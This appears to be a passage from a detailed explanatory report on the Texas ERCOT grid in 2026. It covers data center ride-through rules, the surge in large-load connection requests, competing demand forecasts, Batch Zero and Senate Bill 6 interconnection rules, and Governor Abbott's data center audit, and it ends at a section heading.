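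The capacity each grid has added fits the claim. Since the start of 2022, ERCOT has added 60 GW, about 66% of its 2026 peak, and PJM has added 22 GW, about 14% of its 2026 peak. The comparison somewhat overstates Texas's advantage, because a gigawatt of solar or one-hour batteries is less dependable than a gigawatt of gas.

It is harder to show that the rules caused the building. Texas also has strong sun and plenty of land, which would attract solar developers under any rules. A fair test would compare connection times and withdrawal rates for similar projects in the two grids. FactSet did not do this, and its wording is cautious. Faster connection is a plausible reason for Texas's larger additions, which clearly helped in 2026, but how much the rules contributed is unknown.

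The approach also crowds transmission lines. On the evening of August 26, prices in South and West Texas differed by as much as $300 per MWh because the lines could not carry enough cheap power to where customers needed it.

### When large loads drop off

The last check is how equipment behaves. July was a good month by ERCOT's standard measures. ERCOT scored 187% for controlling frequency, against a required minimum of 100%, and flows never exceeded the limits that protect the grid's most critical lines. The record for data centers and cryptocurrency mines is less reassuring.

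When lightning hits a power line, voltage can dip across a wide area for a fraction of a second, until switches isolate the fault. Most equipment rides through the dip, meaning that it stays connected. Data centers are more sensitive. They can disconnect from the grid within milliseconds and switch to backup power (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). A *large-load ride-through event* occurs when such a site fails to ride through a dip and the grid suddenly loses its load.

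When a lot of load disconnects at once, generation exceeds demand and the grid's frequency rises above 60 cycles a second. If it rises too far, generators shut down to prevent damage, which can turn the surplus into a shortage. ERCOT calculated that the grid can safely lose up to 3,200 MW of load at once.

ERCOT logged 12 of these events in 2025 and eight from January to July 2026, including two in July. The 2026 pace is about 14 a year, slightly faster than in 2025. Since the start of 2023, ERCOT has counted 28 events in which sites dropped at least 100 MW, according to Utility Dive.

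An event large enough to exceed the limit is unlikely for now. The individual July peaks of the sites that ERCOT tracks added up to 4.4 GW, so nearly three-quarters of that load would have to drop off at once. But a single campus like Stargate in Abilene, at its full 1.2 GW, would account for more than a third of the limit, and several such campuses in one area could drop off in response to the same voltage dip.

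As another remedy, ERCOT studied paying for a service that responds within a quarter of a second when frequency gets too high. Raising the limit by 800 MW would require at least 800 MW of this service. More than 1,200 MW could overcorrect in a smaller event and push frequency below 60 Hz. ERCOT concluded that the service would not replace a rule for the sites themselves.

### What NOGRR282 requires

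That rule is Nodal Operating Guide Revision Request 282 (NOGRR282). The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved it 5 to 0 on July 9, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. It applies to "large computational loads", which are mainly data centers and cryptocurrency mines. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains the full text, including how long a site must stay connected at each voltage.

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
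|---|---|
| Above 120% | none |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | no limit |
| 80% to below 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to below 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to below 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

A site may reduce its use during a deep voltage dip, but it must generally return to 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A site that switches to backup power has only half a second. Sites must also stay connected indefinitely while frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 cycles a second.

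If a site fails, its owner has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause, another 90 to submit a plan and 180 more to carry it out. There is no automatic penalty, but if ERCOT sees an imminent risk to the grid, it can make the site disconnect until the owner shows that it can comply.

Industry groups objected to the cost and disputed ERCOT's authority. The head of the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents miners, told Webb that members would pay $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $50 million to $100 million for a 100 MW mine. The Data Center Coalition argued that state law gives ERCOT no power over retail customers. The commission's staff replied that ERCOT can act under authority the commission delegates to it. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, whose members the rule does not affect, said it would sue over any similar rule that affected them.

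The most important limit on NOGRR282 is its exemption for sites that were already running, or had approval to energize, by November 14, 2025, and for some that had signed and funded their connection agreements by then. The Data Center Coalition wanted a later date and first proposed January 1, 2027. Sites with approval totaled 7.5 GW in October 2025 and about 9.5 GW in July 2026, so nearly four-fifths of the approved load is probably exempt unless its owners make major changes. The rule can keep new campuses from adding to the problem, but most of the sites that could drop off in the summer of 2026 can still do so.

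## Turning connection requests into a demand forecast

By June 2026, ERCOT had requests to connect 474 GW of large loads, more than five times the record peak of 91.1 GW set the following month. ERCOT doesn't expect developers to build all of it, so it must estimate how much will arrive and when. It uses its long-term forecast to plan transmission lines and to judge whether Texas will have enough power plants. If the forecast is far too high, customers may pay for lines that few sites use, and if it is too low, the grid may run short of power.

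### How the queue grew

The large-load queue lists these requests and includes sites that already draw power. It grew about sevenfold between December 2024 and June 2026.

| Date | Size of the queue |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | 38 GW |
| December 2024 | 63 GW |
| Late 2025 | 226 GW |
| March 2026 | 410 GW |
| April 2026 | 446 GW |
| May 2026 | 439 GW |
| June 2026 | 474 GW |

The June figure comes from *ERCOT Update* (2026), a presentation to a state Senate committee by Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive. Data centers made up about 90% of the load. The starting figure is less certain. Henry's *Large Load Update* gives just under 72 GW for about November 2024, which is higher than the usual figure for December.

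Much of the growth in early 2026 came in March, when the total rose by 172 GW, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial project that compiles ERCOT's status reports. Most of that increase came from 137 new submissions totaling about 140 GW. ERCOT added them all at once, so the jump doesn't mean that interest in Texas surged that month.

ERCOT's old process was built for a queue of 40 to 50 projects, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. By July 28, 2026, Vegas counted 688 projects requesting a total of about 498 GW.

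### How far the requests have progressed

Most of the queue is at a very early stage. The table uses the April 2026 totals from ERCOT (2026).

| Stage | Load | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to energize but not operational | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Observed drawing power | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

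The label "No studies submitted" is slightly misleading because the category also includes load that ERCOT reviewed and did not approve, according to its June overview (ERCOT, 2026). That load stays in the category until someone finds a way to connect it or the customer cancels.

The early stages shrank before July 10, the deadline for entering Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of many large-load requests. By July 28, projects without a qualifying study made up 274 GW, or 55% of the queue. That category is defined differently from the early stages, but many developers probably finished their studies to meet the deadline.

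### Speculative and duplicate requests

Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* points out that a developer can have land, an announced size and a place in the queue without financing, a customer or a workable grid connection. Such a request is speculative. The developer may build if it secures all three, and holding a place in the queue keeps that option open.

Some developers also request power for the same campus at several substations, according to the energy news site Clean Power Press (2026). It reports that ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) consider a meaningful share of requests speculative or duplicate, but gives no count.

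Duplicate requests can inflate a forecast even after planners discount it for projects that won't be built. If a company wants one 1 GW campus but requests 1 GW at each of three substations, the queue grows by 3 GW. Planners who assume that 55% of requested load gets built would then expect 1.65 GW from a company that will build at most 1 GW. They have to remove the duplicates before they apply a completion rate.

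### How ERCOT built its 2025 forecast

ERCOT assembled its 2025 long-term forecast from six parts:

forecast = base + electric vehicles + flexible loads + contracts + officer letters − rooftop solar

- The base is ordinary growth in homes, businesses and industry, under normal weather. The normal summer peak is the average of the peaks that the model gives for the weather of 2008 to 2024.
- Flexible loads are mainly cryptocurrency mines, which ERCOT expects to cut their use by half in the summer peak hours.
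- Contracts are planned large loads with a signed agreement and a financial commitment.
- Officer letters cover planned large loads without a signed agreement. An officer of the local utility vouches for each one in writing.

ERCOT then reduced the utilities' figures for contracts and officer letters, based on its experience with recent projects. Projects due between 2022 and 2024 had started an average of 180 days late. Data centers due in those years had reached peaks averaging 49.8% of the power they had requested. Of the officer-letter projects due in 2024, 55.4% had started drawing power.

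The adjusted forecast put the peak at 94.7 GW in 2026 and 144.5 GW in 2031. Energy use would grow faster than the peak because data centers run day and night. Load would average about 118 GW across 2031, compared with 74.5 GW in the record week of 2026.

### A worked example: one 1,000 MW request

Take an invented data center with an officer letter. Its developer plans to draw 400 MW from April 1, 2028, and 1,000 MW from April 1, 2029. ERCOT's 2025 factors turn the request into expected demand in three steps:

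1. Delay each date by 180 days. The 400 MW now arrives on September 28, 2028, and the full 1,000 MW on September 28, 2029.
2. Multiply by 49.8%, the share of requested power that data centers had used.
3. Multiply by 55.4%, the chance that the project starts at all.

| August of | Requested | After the delay | Share used | Expected demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 400 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 1,000 MW | 400 MW | 199 MW | 110 MW |
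| 2030 | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 498 MW | 276 MW |

With a signed contract, the project would skip the third step, and its expected demand in 2030 would be 498 MW.

The 276 MW is an average over many such projects. This campus will probably draw either nothing or something near 500 MW. Across hundreds of projects, the errors would largely cancel if the projects were independent, but data centers depend on the same AI boom and equipment makers, so many could fail or succeed together.

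The factors are also uncertain. The 49.8% comes from young data centers, which may fill up later. The 55.4% counts projects instead of megawatts, so it would be too high if the largest projects fail most often. ERCOT may also have counted late projects as failures, in which case the method discounts them twice. None of the factors describes requests at the earliest stage. If only one in ten of those succeeded, for example, a 1,000 MW request would add about 50 MW.

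### Why the April 2026 forecast reached 368 GW

ERCOT's next forecast more than doubled the expected peak for 2031, largely because it used the utilities' figures without these discounts. Senate Bill 6, the 2025 Texas law on large loads, led to a new PUCT rule on what the forecast must include. Under the rule, ERCOT (2026) asked utilities in February to list future large loads and provide a notarized statement that each met the required conditions. It also asked about medium loads of 25 to 75 MW, which needed no statement.

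Vegas (2026), in *CEO Update*, gave the results to ERCOT's board in April. The table compares them with the 2025 forecast.

| Summer peak | 2025 forecast | April 2026, without new medium and large loads | April 2026, with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 94.7 GW | 98.1 GW | 112.4 GW |
| 2027 | 104.3 GW | 100.9 GW | 152.9 GW |
| 2028 | 121.5 GW | 102.4 GW | 221.4 GW |
| 2029 | 128.9 GW | 105.4 GW | 278.0 GW |
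| 2030 | 138.9 GW | 107.3 GW | 319.7 GW |
| 2031 | 144.5 GW | 108.0 GW | 346.7 GW |
| 2032 | none | 111.3 GW | 367.8 GW |

The demand forecast for 2032 was 367,790 MW. New large loads accounted for 243.0 GW of it, including 228.4 GW from data centers, and medium loads apparently accounted for the other 13.5 GW of new demand. Bloomberg Law's *ERCOT Forecasts Unprecedented Power Demand Growth* (2026) equated the rise from the 2023 record with adding almost 300 large nuclear reactors.

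In a news release published the same day as the forecast, ERCOT (2026) wrote that the forecast "is not a prediction of what will be built", and Vegas called it higher than expected growth. Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, told the PUCT that ERCOT had concerns about using it to plan power lines or judge reliability, according to Utility Dive. PUCT leaders also thought it was probably too high, according to Particle News' *ERCOT says Texas load forecast quadrupling by 2032 is overstated*. Regulators were partly responsible, because they had earlier refused to let ERCOT exclude certain loads without connection agreements, as RTO Insider's *ERCOT, PUC Refining Future Load Projections* reported.

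Restoring the 2025 discounts would lower the forecast a lot, but the peak would still be 193 to 249 GW. A delay of about half a year and a 49.8% factor for data centers reduce the 243 GW of large loads in 2032 to about 124 GW. If none of the projects had a signed contract, the 55.4% factor would reduce that further, to 69 GW. Medium loads and the rest of the forecast make up the remainder of the peak. Either the demand is real, or the 2025 factors are too high for a queue that has since filled with much larger and less certain projects.

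### The choice of Batch Zero

The rule lets ERCOT request an adjustment based on "actual historical realization rates" or other credible, independent evidence, according to Texas Scorecard. ERCOT requested one on May 18 and offered the PUCT two methods.

**Historical realization.** ERCOT would check how many data centers and mines had started, out of those that utilities had listed in 2025 with a start date before March 1, 2026. It used grid measurements, satellite images and its own project records to check. It would then apply the share that had started to the data centers and mines in the new forecast.

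ERCOT would replace the utilities' list with the "base load" in Batch Zero, meaning projects mature enough to keep their full requested size without a new study. It would add these projects to ordinary growth and the medium loads.

ERCOT preferred Batch Zero. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) explains that the study will produce a plan for building transmission lines and that its entry criteria had received more scrutiny from the industry. The drawback was that the figures would not be ready until mid-August. The PUCT chose Batch Zero on June 18, and ERCOT (2026) reported in its June bulletin that the commissioners believed this would ground planning in "actual numbers".

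Those numbers still involve a prediction, because the method counts every base-load project at full size and leaves out every project that still needs study. On July 28, 65 GW was eligible as base load, another 25 GW might become base load, and 114 GW needed study. If 65 to 90 GW ran at full size by 2032, the forecast peak would be about 190 to 215 GW, or somewhat less if the base load includes sites that already draw power. But if data centers keep using half of what they request, 65 GW of base load would add only about 32 GW. Leaving out the 114 GW biases the forecast downward, since some of those projects will surely be built.

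Well-informed estimates of how much load would qualify differed widely. In June, ERCOT expected roughly 100 GW or more to enter the study, as base load or for further analysis. *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) gives an estimate of 21.7 GW from the data company Enverus. By late July, about 205 GW was eligible, although ERCOT had not made its final decisions.

### Reports delayed by the audit

On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT to verify data center projects before advancing them, and ERCOT canceled the classifications due on August 7. The adjusted forecast depends on those classifications, so ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) recommended holding the forecast until they were final. ERCOT warned that waiting would delay a major reliability assessment and could delay the December 2026 Capacity, Demand and Reserves report, which compares expected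 supply with expected peak load.

ERCOT had already skipped the May edition of that report because it had no usable forecast. For a national reliability assessment, ERCOT (2026) submitted a placeholder that combined the new base forecast with the large loads from the 2025 forecast. It planned to replace the placeholder with the Batch Zero version in September.

ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Neither the adjusted forecast nor a new capacity report appears to have come out by early December 2026.

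### Comparing the later projections

Other figures in the news are for different years and use different assumptions. The table converts each into the yearly growth needed to reach it from the 2026 peak of 91.1 GW.

| Projection | Peak | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, April 2026 | 368 GW in 2032 | 26% |
| Demand doubling by 2032 | about 182 GW | 12% |
| ERCOT, 2025 adjusted | 144.5 GW in 2031 | 10% |
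| Ascend Analytics | 120 GW in 2030 | 7% |
| ERCOT, as quoted in September 2026 | 154 GW in 2035 | 6% |

Cobler (2026) reported the forecast in late July in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*. The 182 GW figure is based on peak load doubling from its 2026 level. If the forecast refers to annual energy use, the peak would probably rise less, because data centers make load flatter.

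The 154 GW figure comes from Ascend Analytics' September news item, which attributes it to ERCOT's long-term forecast. It is probably an extension of the 2025 forecast, since ordinary growth of about 1.6% a year would raise that forecast's 144.5 GW in 2031 to 154 GW in 2035. If so, it includes few large loads beyond those planned by early 2025. It can't come from the April 2026 forecast, which nearly reaches 154 GW in 2027.

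All five projections require the peak to grow much faster than it did between 2023 and 2026, when it rose by about 2% a year.

### Will there be enough power plants?

The 120 GW forecast by Ascend Analytics, a consultancy, is lower than ERCOT's figures for 2030 because the firm expects supply shortages to limit demand. It argues that over 80% of the new large loads seeking to connect will lack matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). It cites a shortage of gas turbines, long development times and delays in connecting new plants as the obstacles.

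Ascend's two figures are consistent. A rise from 91 to 120 GW is 29 GW, or about 15% of the 199.5 GW of new large loads that utilities listed for 2030. Even if those sites accounted for all the growth, about 85% of their requested load would go unserved.

Recent construction supports the argument. In June, *CEO Update* (Vegas, 2026) reported the capacity added between mid-October 2025 and mid-May 2026. The table extends that pace through the end of 2030, assuming that solar panels produce an average of a quarter of their capacity and wind turbines a third.

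| Source | Added in seven months | At that pace, by the end of 2030 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and diesel | 1.5 GW | 12 GW | up to 12 GW |
| Solar | 4.2 GW | 34 GW | about 8 GW |
| Wind | 0.1 GW | 1 GW | under 1 GW |
| Batteries | 4.9 GW | 39 GW | none, since they only store power |

The new plants would produce about 21 GW on average, roughly a tenth of the new large loads listed for 2030. Construction may speed up. Modo Energy's *ERCOT Market Outlook Report* (2026) forecasts 41.5 GW of new solar and batteries in 2026 and 2027, about a third more than at this pace. But it forecasts that the surplus will be short-lived as development slows and demand keeps growing.

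Gas plants can run day and night, as data centers do, so turbine supply matters most. Supplying even 20% of the listed large loads from new gas plants would take 40 GW, about half the gas capacity that developers have asked to connect. Texas would have to build gas plants more than three times as fast as it did last winter and spring. ERCOT's totals by fuel don't show which projects have turbines on order, and a project without turbines on order is unlikely to run by 2030 if the shortage is as severe as Ascend believes.

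The 80% figure can still mislead, because many of the listed sites would never be built even with unlimited power. Applying ERCOT's 2025 factors to the 199.5 GW would give less than 60 GW of expected demand if none of that load had signed contracts. Supply for 40 GW would then cover about two-thirds of what the sites actually needed.

New load also doesn't need an equal amount of new generation. The grid had over 20 GW to spare at the July 22 peak and more in milder weather. A data center that shut down or ran its own generators on the evenings when supply was tightest could use that existing supply for the rest of the year. So far, data centers have rarely been that flexible, even during the January 2026 winter storm.

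Ascend is therefore probably right that supply will keep load far below the utilities' figures for 2030. Its 120 GW figure depends on how fast developers can get turbines and how willing data centers are to cut their power use, and both could change before then.

### What summer 2026 can test

The July peak gives a first check on several forecasts for 2026.

| Forecast | 2026 peak | Compared with the actual 91.1 GW |
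|---|---|---|
| June 2026 summer forecast | 92.2 GW | 1% too high |
| ERCOT's expected range in April 2026 | 90.5 to 98 GW | within the range |
| 2025 adjusted forecast | 94.7 GW | 4% too high |
| April 2026, without new medium and large loads | 98.1 GW | 8% too high |
| April 2026, with them | 112.4 GW | 23% too high |

The June forecast missed the peak by only 1.1 GW, but luck may have helped, because weather and voluntary cuts by large customers can each move the peak by several gigawatts. ERCOT also made the forecast only seven weeks before the peak, when nearly all the customers that mattered were already connected, so its accuracy is almost no evidence that forecasts for 2032 will be accurate.

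The April forecast overestimated demand by far more than weather or voluntary cuts can explain. Utilities had listed 11.4 GW of new large loads for 2026. Between March and July, the metered demand of the large loads that ERCOT tracks rose by about 0.5 GW, or 4% of the listed amount. More sites may have started later in the year, but a delay of a few months probably doesn't explain such a large shortfall.

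The 2025 forecast also overestimated energy use. It projected growth of about 15% from 2025 to 2026, but demand in the first nine months of 2026 grew by 5.4%.

Summer 2027 will be a harder test for the April forecast, which puts that year's peak at 152.9 GW. It won't do much to distinguish the other forecasts. Steady growth would put the 2027 peak at about 98 GW on the way to Ascend's 120 GW, about 97 GW on the way to 154 GW in 2035, and about 102 GW on the way to doubling by 2032. One hot or mild summer could hide those differences. The metered demand of large loads, which ERCOT reports every month, should show sooner whether the growth is arriving.

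## Deciding which data centers may connect

A large data center in Texas needs permission from its local utility and from ERCOT before it can draw power. In early December 2026, ERCOT was withholding final permission from new data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more because Governor Greg Abbott had ordered an audit in August. The PUCT, the state regulator, had adopted its main standards for connecting only in September, and ERCOT had not finished Batch Zero.

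### One site, from request to power

Take an invented 600 MW data center. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, known as Senate Bill 6, covers it because the law applies to new or expanded sites with a total load above 75 MW. The PUCT may lower that threshold if it finds a reason to. The site goes through six steps:

1. The developer applies to the local utility, pays $100,000 for a first study, and shows a legal right to the land, such as ownership or a lease.
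2. The utility studies whether its lines can carry the load. If the developer later asks for more power, it pays another fee.
3. The developer makes a financial commitment toward the lines the site needs. This can be security (a refundable guarantee) set in dollars per megawatt, a payment toward construction, or security for equipment that the utility orders early.
4. ERCOT classifies the site in Batch Zero, which determines whether it needs further study.
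5. ERCOT checks that the grid would stay stable with the site running. It does this every quarter, and a site that wants to start between April and June 2027 had to qualify for the round of November 1, 2026.
6. ERCOT gives its approval to energize.

At the first step, the developer must also disclose any similar request in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. It may leave out competitive details, and the utility may share the disclosure only with the PUCT and ERCOT. ERCOT can compare disclosures from different utilities to look for duplicate requests, since each utility sees only the requests made to it.

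A data center that wants to share a connection with an existing power plant needs a separate review. A final rule published by the Texas Secretary of State gives ERCOT 120 days to study the arrangement and the PUCT another 60 days to decide. If the PUCT misses its deadline, the arrangement is approved by law. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) reports that in July the PUCT approved an AI data center next to a wind farm on condition that the data center cut its load quickly in grid emergencies.

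### Which rules are final

Senate Bill 6 left most of the details to the PUCT, which had settled some of them by early December 2026.

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Fees, disclosure and financial security | Final. The PUCT adopted the standards on September 18, 2026. |
| Data centers beside existing power plants | Final. |
| Large loads in ERCOT's forecast | Final. ERCOT used the rule for its April 2026 forecast. |
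| Batch Zero | Final. The PUCT approved ERCOT's rules on June 18, 2026. |
| Transmission charges | Proposed in July 2026. The law's deadline for a final rule is December 31. |

Articles from the spring about deposits and penalties may describe a draft that the PUCT later changed. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, covers the March version. Comments on that version were due on April 17.

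The final standards are easier on developers. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reported that the PUCT dropped a non-refundable fee and gave sites more time to start drawing power. The fee would have been $50,000 per megawatt, or $30 million for the 600 MW site, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). The site now pays the $100,000 study charge and provides largely refundable security.

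### Why separate studies stopped working

Until 2026, ERCOT and the utilities studied large projects one at a time. That works when projects are far apart, but not when many of them need the same lines.

Suppose a line can carry another 1,000 MW, and three developers each plan a 600 MW data center on it. If each study leaves out the other two projects, all three projects pass, but together they would overload the line by 800 MW. If the studies take the projects in order, the first passes and the other two need a new line. But if the first developer then withdraws, the second can use the existing line, and the studies for both remaining projects are out of date.

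The work grows quickly with more projects. With ten projects on one line, a withdrawal by the first can force nine new studies. If the developers withdraw one after another from the front, the total can reach 45. Utility Dive reported that officials called the old process "lengthy and repetitive".

Batch Zero studies the projects together. In the example, ERCOT would compare the full 1,800 MW of demand with the old line's capacity and plan one upgrade for the missing 800 MW. But if one developer withdrew after the study, the other two would need only 200 MW more than the old line can carry, and the planned upgrade would be four times as large as needed. The quality of a joint study therefore depends on which projects ERCOT selects for it.

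In June 2026, ERCOT's board adopted two rule changes for the new process. PGRR 145, a revision to ERCOT's Planning Guide, contains the entry requirements and deadlines for Batch Zero. NPRR 1325 makes related changes to the Nodal Protocols, ERCOT's market rules.

The new framework also provides a way to connect for customers who let ERCOT cut their power use when local lines are full, according to the American Public Power Association. In the example, the third data center might connect before the upgrade is ready if it agreed to shut down whenever the line reached its limit. Customers can also build their own generation to reduce what they need from the grid. A site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process.

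### Getting into Batch Zero

Batch Zero has two categories, and projects that fit neither do not qualify. *Base load* projects keep their full requested size, while *studied load* projects must wait for the joint study to determine how much the grid can carry. Developers had to send their documents to the local utility by July 10 for base load and July 24 for studied load.

Base-load status is worth a lot to a developer, so ERCOT asks for signs that the project is real. Depending on the project's route into the category, these can include:

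- orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive
- a formal instruction to the utility to start building the connection
- a confirmed customer for the data center
- binding contracts with a general contractor and a substation contractor
- proof of financial security and of control of the site

For several of these items, ERCOT accepted an attestation, the developer's own legal declaration that it meets the requirement. A project could therefore qualify as base load on a false or optimistic attestation unless someone checked the supporting documents.

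Developers must also submit a *dynamic model*, a computer model of how the site behaves when voltage or frequency changes. By August 20, ERCOT (2026) had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18% (roughly 52) acceptable on first review. If a developer doesn't fix a faulty model within 24 days, ERCOT removes the project from Batch Zero. ERCOT also noted wide variation in how developers submitted their data, so the low pass rate doesn't measure how many projects are speculative.

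Another 41 requests came from developers who could not meet an entry requirement and wanted an exception. ERCOT planned to consider 11 of them, nine about the deadline for financial security and two about a form for sites that accept curtailment. It planned to reject at least 27, most of which lacked the required utility study. (ERCOT's categories add up to 38, so three requests are unexplained.)

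### Who pays for the lines

A large site can require both its own connection, such as a substation and a short line, and work on the wider grid, which may serve many customers. Senate Bill 6 requires large customers to contribute to the cost of their own connections under new agreements, but leaves the PUCT to decide how to share the cost of the wider grid.

All customers now share that cost through the four coincident peak (4CP) charge. In the invented example of that charge, lines cost $5.6 billion a year and the peaks average 80 GW, so the rate is $70,000 per megawatt. Suppose new data centers ask for 1,000 MW, and serving them requires lines that cost another $100 million a year.

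| What the data centers do | New rate per MW | Change for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 1,000 MW at the peaks | $70,370 | +0.5% |
| Draw power, but cut to zero at the peaks | $71,250 | +1.8% |
| Never open | $71,250 | +1.8% |

In the first case, the data centers pay about $70 million a year, which covers most of the new cost. If the new lines cost $70 million a year, other customers would pay the same as before, and if the lines cost less, they would pay less. Data centers will raise everyone's transmission charges if the lines built for them are unusually expensive or if they don't use those lines.

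The third case is an example of stranded costs, which Senate Bill 6 aims to minimize. Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* explains that these are costs for infrastructure that too few customers use, and that other ratepayers would have to bear them. Security offers some protection because the utility can deduct unpaid bills from it. But the law requires the utility to refund at least part of what is left when a customer withdraws, so security does little to discourage a developer from reserving power it may never need.

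The PUCT dropped a fee of $50,000 per megawatt that would have discouraged this more. Keeping all 474 GW of requests in the queue would have cost developers $23.7 billion, and many would surely have withdrawn instead. According to Novaknown, the final rule also lets a site fall up to 24 months behind schedule before the utility must report the site's unused capacity to ERCOT. If a campus due to reach full power in July 2028 doesn't, the utility may not have to report the gap until July 2030.

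Developers and utilities had both objected to the March draft. Greenberg Traurig warned of large penalties for developers whose sites start up slowly. This is a reasonable concern, since a late transformer can delay a genuine project as easily as a speculative one. The law firm also expected utilities to lose earnings, because the draft would have subtracted fees and forfeited security from the investment on which utilities earn a return. The same subtraction would have lowered other customers' bills.

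The July proposal to bill large customers as soon as the grid can serve them could partly offset the softening. If the PUCT adopts it, reserving 600 MW for two years without using it will become expensive.

### Cutting power in an emergency

Senate Bill 6 created two kinds of compulsory cuts for large sites and one paid service.

| Which sites | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| New large loads with backup generators that cover at least half their demand | After ERCOT has used all its market reserves except those that steady the grid's frequency | ERCOT can direct the utility to make the site run its generators or cut its load. |
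| Most sites connected directly to the transmission grid after December 31, 2025 | When utilities have to cut off customers | The utility can cut the site's load too. |
| Sites of 75 MW or more that sell this service to ERCOT | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | The site cuts its load until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely release it. |

If the 600 MW data center has 350 MW of backup generators, they cover 58% of its demand, and ERCOT can order it to use them. If it has only 250 MW, or 42%, the first power doesn't apply. The utility can still cut off the site in the second situation, unless the site counts as a critical industrial customer or gas facility.

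These powers have limits. A site can't break emissions rules to comply, which may restrict how long it can run diesel generators. The paid service excludes customers that already cut their use when power is expensive, so most cryptocurrency miners probably can't join.

The mandatory cuts also do not apply to most of the data centers and mines that contributed to the record load. Nearly four-fifths of the load with approval to energize in July 2026 already had it in October 2025, before the law's cutoff date. NOGRR282 has a similar gap.

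### The governor's two directives

Abbott first intervened on June 10, 2026, when he told the PUCT and ERCOT to do what they could to protect ratepayers from the costs of data center expansion, according to Law360's *Abbott Wants Ratepayer Protections From Data Center Costs*. He also recommended new laws on data centers that day. *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down* (Martinez, 2026) called this a striking step for a Republican governor in a state known for welcoming business.

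The second directive, on August 3, had a more immediate effect. It ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of all data centers going through ERCOT's process, to be complete before any of them moved forward. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists five kinds of information that each project must provide:

- tax breaks, grants and other public money it receives or expects
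- yearly and peak electricity use, and any power plants it is building or buying power from
- yearly and peak water use, the source of the water, and the type of cooling
- measures to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors
- who owns and controls the project

ERCOT had already planned to audit some projects, according to ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). The directive changed the schedule and added questions. Few of the new questions concern whether the grid can serve the site, which ERCOT had mainly used its studies to determine.

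### What the audit covers

ERCOT divided the work into two parts. The first is an eligibility check of Batch Zero projects that have not started up. Officials told the PUCT in August that the check covered about 250 to 300 projects, mostly data centers, with about 200 GW of future demand, more than twice the record peak.

To check developers' attestations, ERCOT can ask for supporting documents such as purchase orders, contracts and bank statements. It also planned to inspect some base-load sites that want power before April 2027. Developers can explain any inconsistency. ERCOT disqualifies a project from Batch Zero if the project fails the check or the developer doesn't respond.

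The second part, a community impact review, collects the information Abbott asked for. It covers medium data centers and mines of 25 to 75 MW as well as the large ones. Weber (2026) reported the total in September in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*. That total is consistent with the count of 250 to 300 large projects, because ERCOT also had 157 medium projects on file in April, for a sum of 407 to 457.

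ERCOT's published plan sets no penalty for a poor answer in the second part. A confidential version of the report will name the projects that don't respond, but a data center that plans to use a lot of scarce water could still pass the eligibility check. Abbott's order threatens to deny a connection to any project that violates PUCT, ERCOT or state law requirements. The review could stop a project over its water use or noise only if those requirements included limits on them.

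### Effect on the Batch Zero calendar

ERCOT paused the study on the day of the directive and postponed the classifications due on August 7. It asked the PUCT for permission to issue conditional classifications by August 31, with final ones to follow the audit.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Original deadline for classification | August 7, 2026 |
| Requested date for conditional classification | August 31, 2026 |
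| Both audit reports due | December 10, 2026 |
| PUCT meeting after the reports | December 17, 2026 |
| Batch Zero study results due | April 9, 2027 |

As of August 20, ERCOT had not asked to move the April date, because it didn't yet know how the delay would affect the study. The date looks hard to keep, since the original plan left 245 days between classification and results, and only 113 days remain after the December 17 meeting. ERCOT can make up some of the time by working from the conditional classifications, but every project it disqualifies in December changes the load it has to study.

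Later steps could also be delayed. Before the directive, ERCOT expected to open applications for the next group, Batch 1, in summer 2027 and to finish the transmission plan for Batch Zero that fall, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026).

ERCOT also tried to keep the delay from making sites miss the quarterly stability checks, which they can enter only after receiving their final base-load classification. Without an exception, six large loads totaling 1,959 MW would have missed the August round and their planned start in early 2027. Up to 17 more, totaling 6,874 MW, could have missed the November round.

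On December 7, The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported that ERCOT would release the audit's results later that week. The most informative figure will be how many megawatts ERCOT disqualifies. If it removes a large share of the 200 GW, the forecasts that count base load at full size were too high. Removing a small share would be weaker evidence that those forecasts were not too high, because a project can have real contracts and still use half the power it requested.

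### Whether the pause was a moratorium

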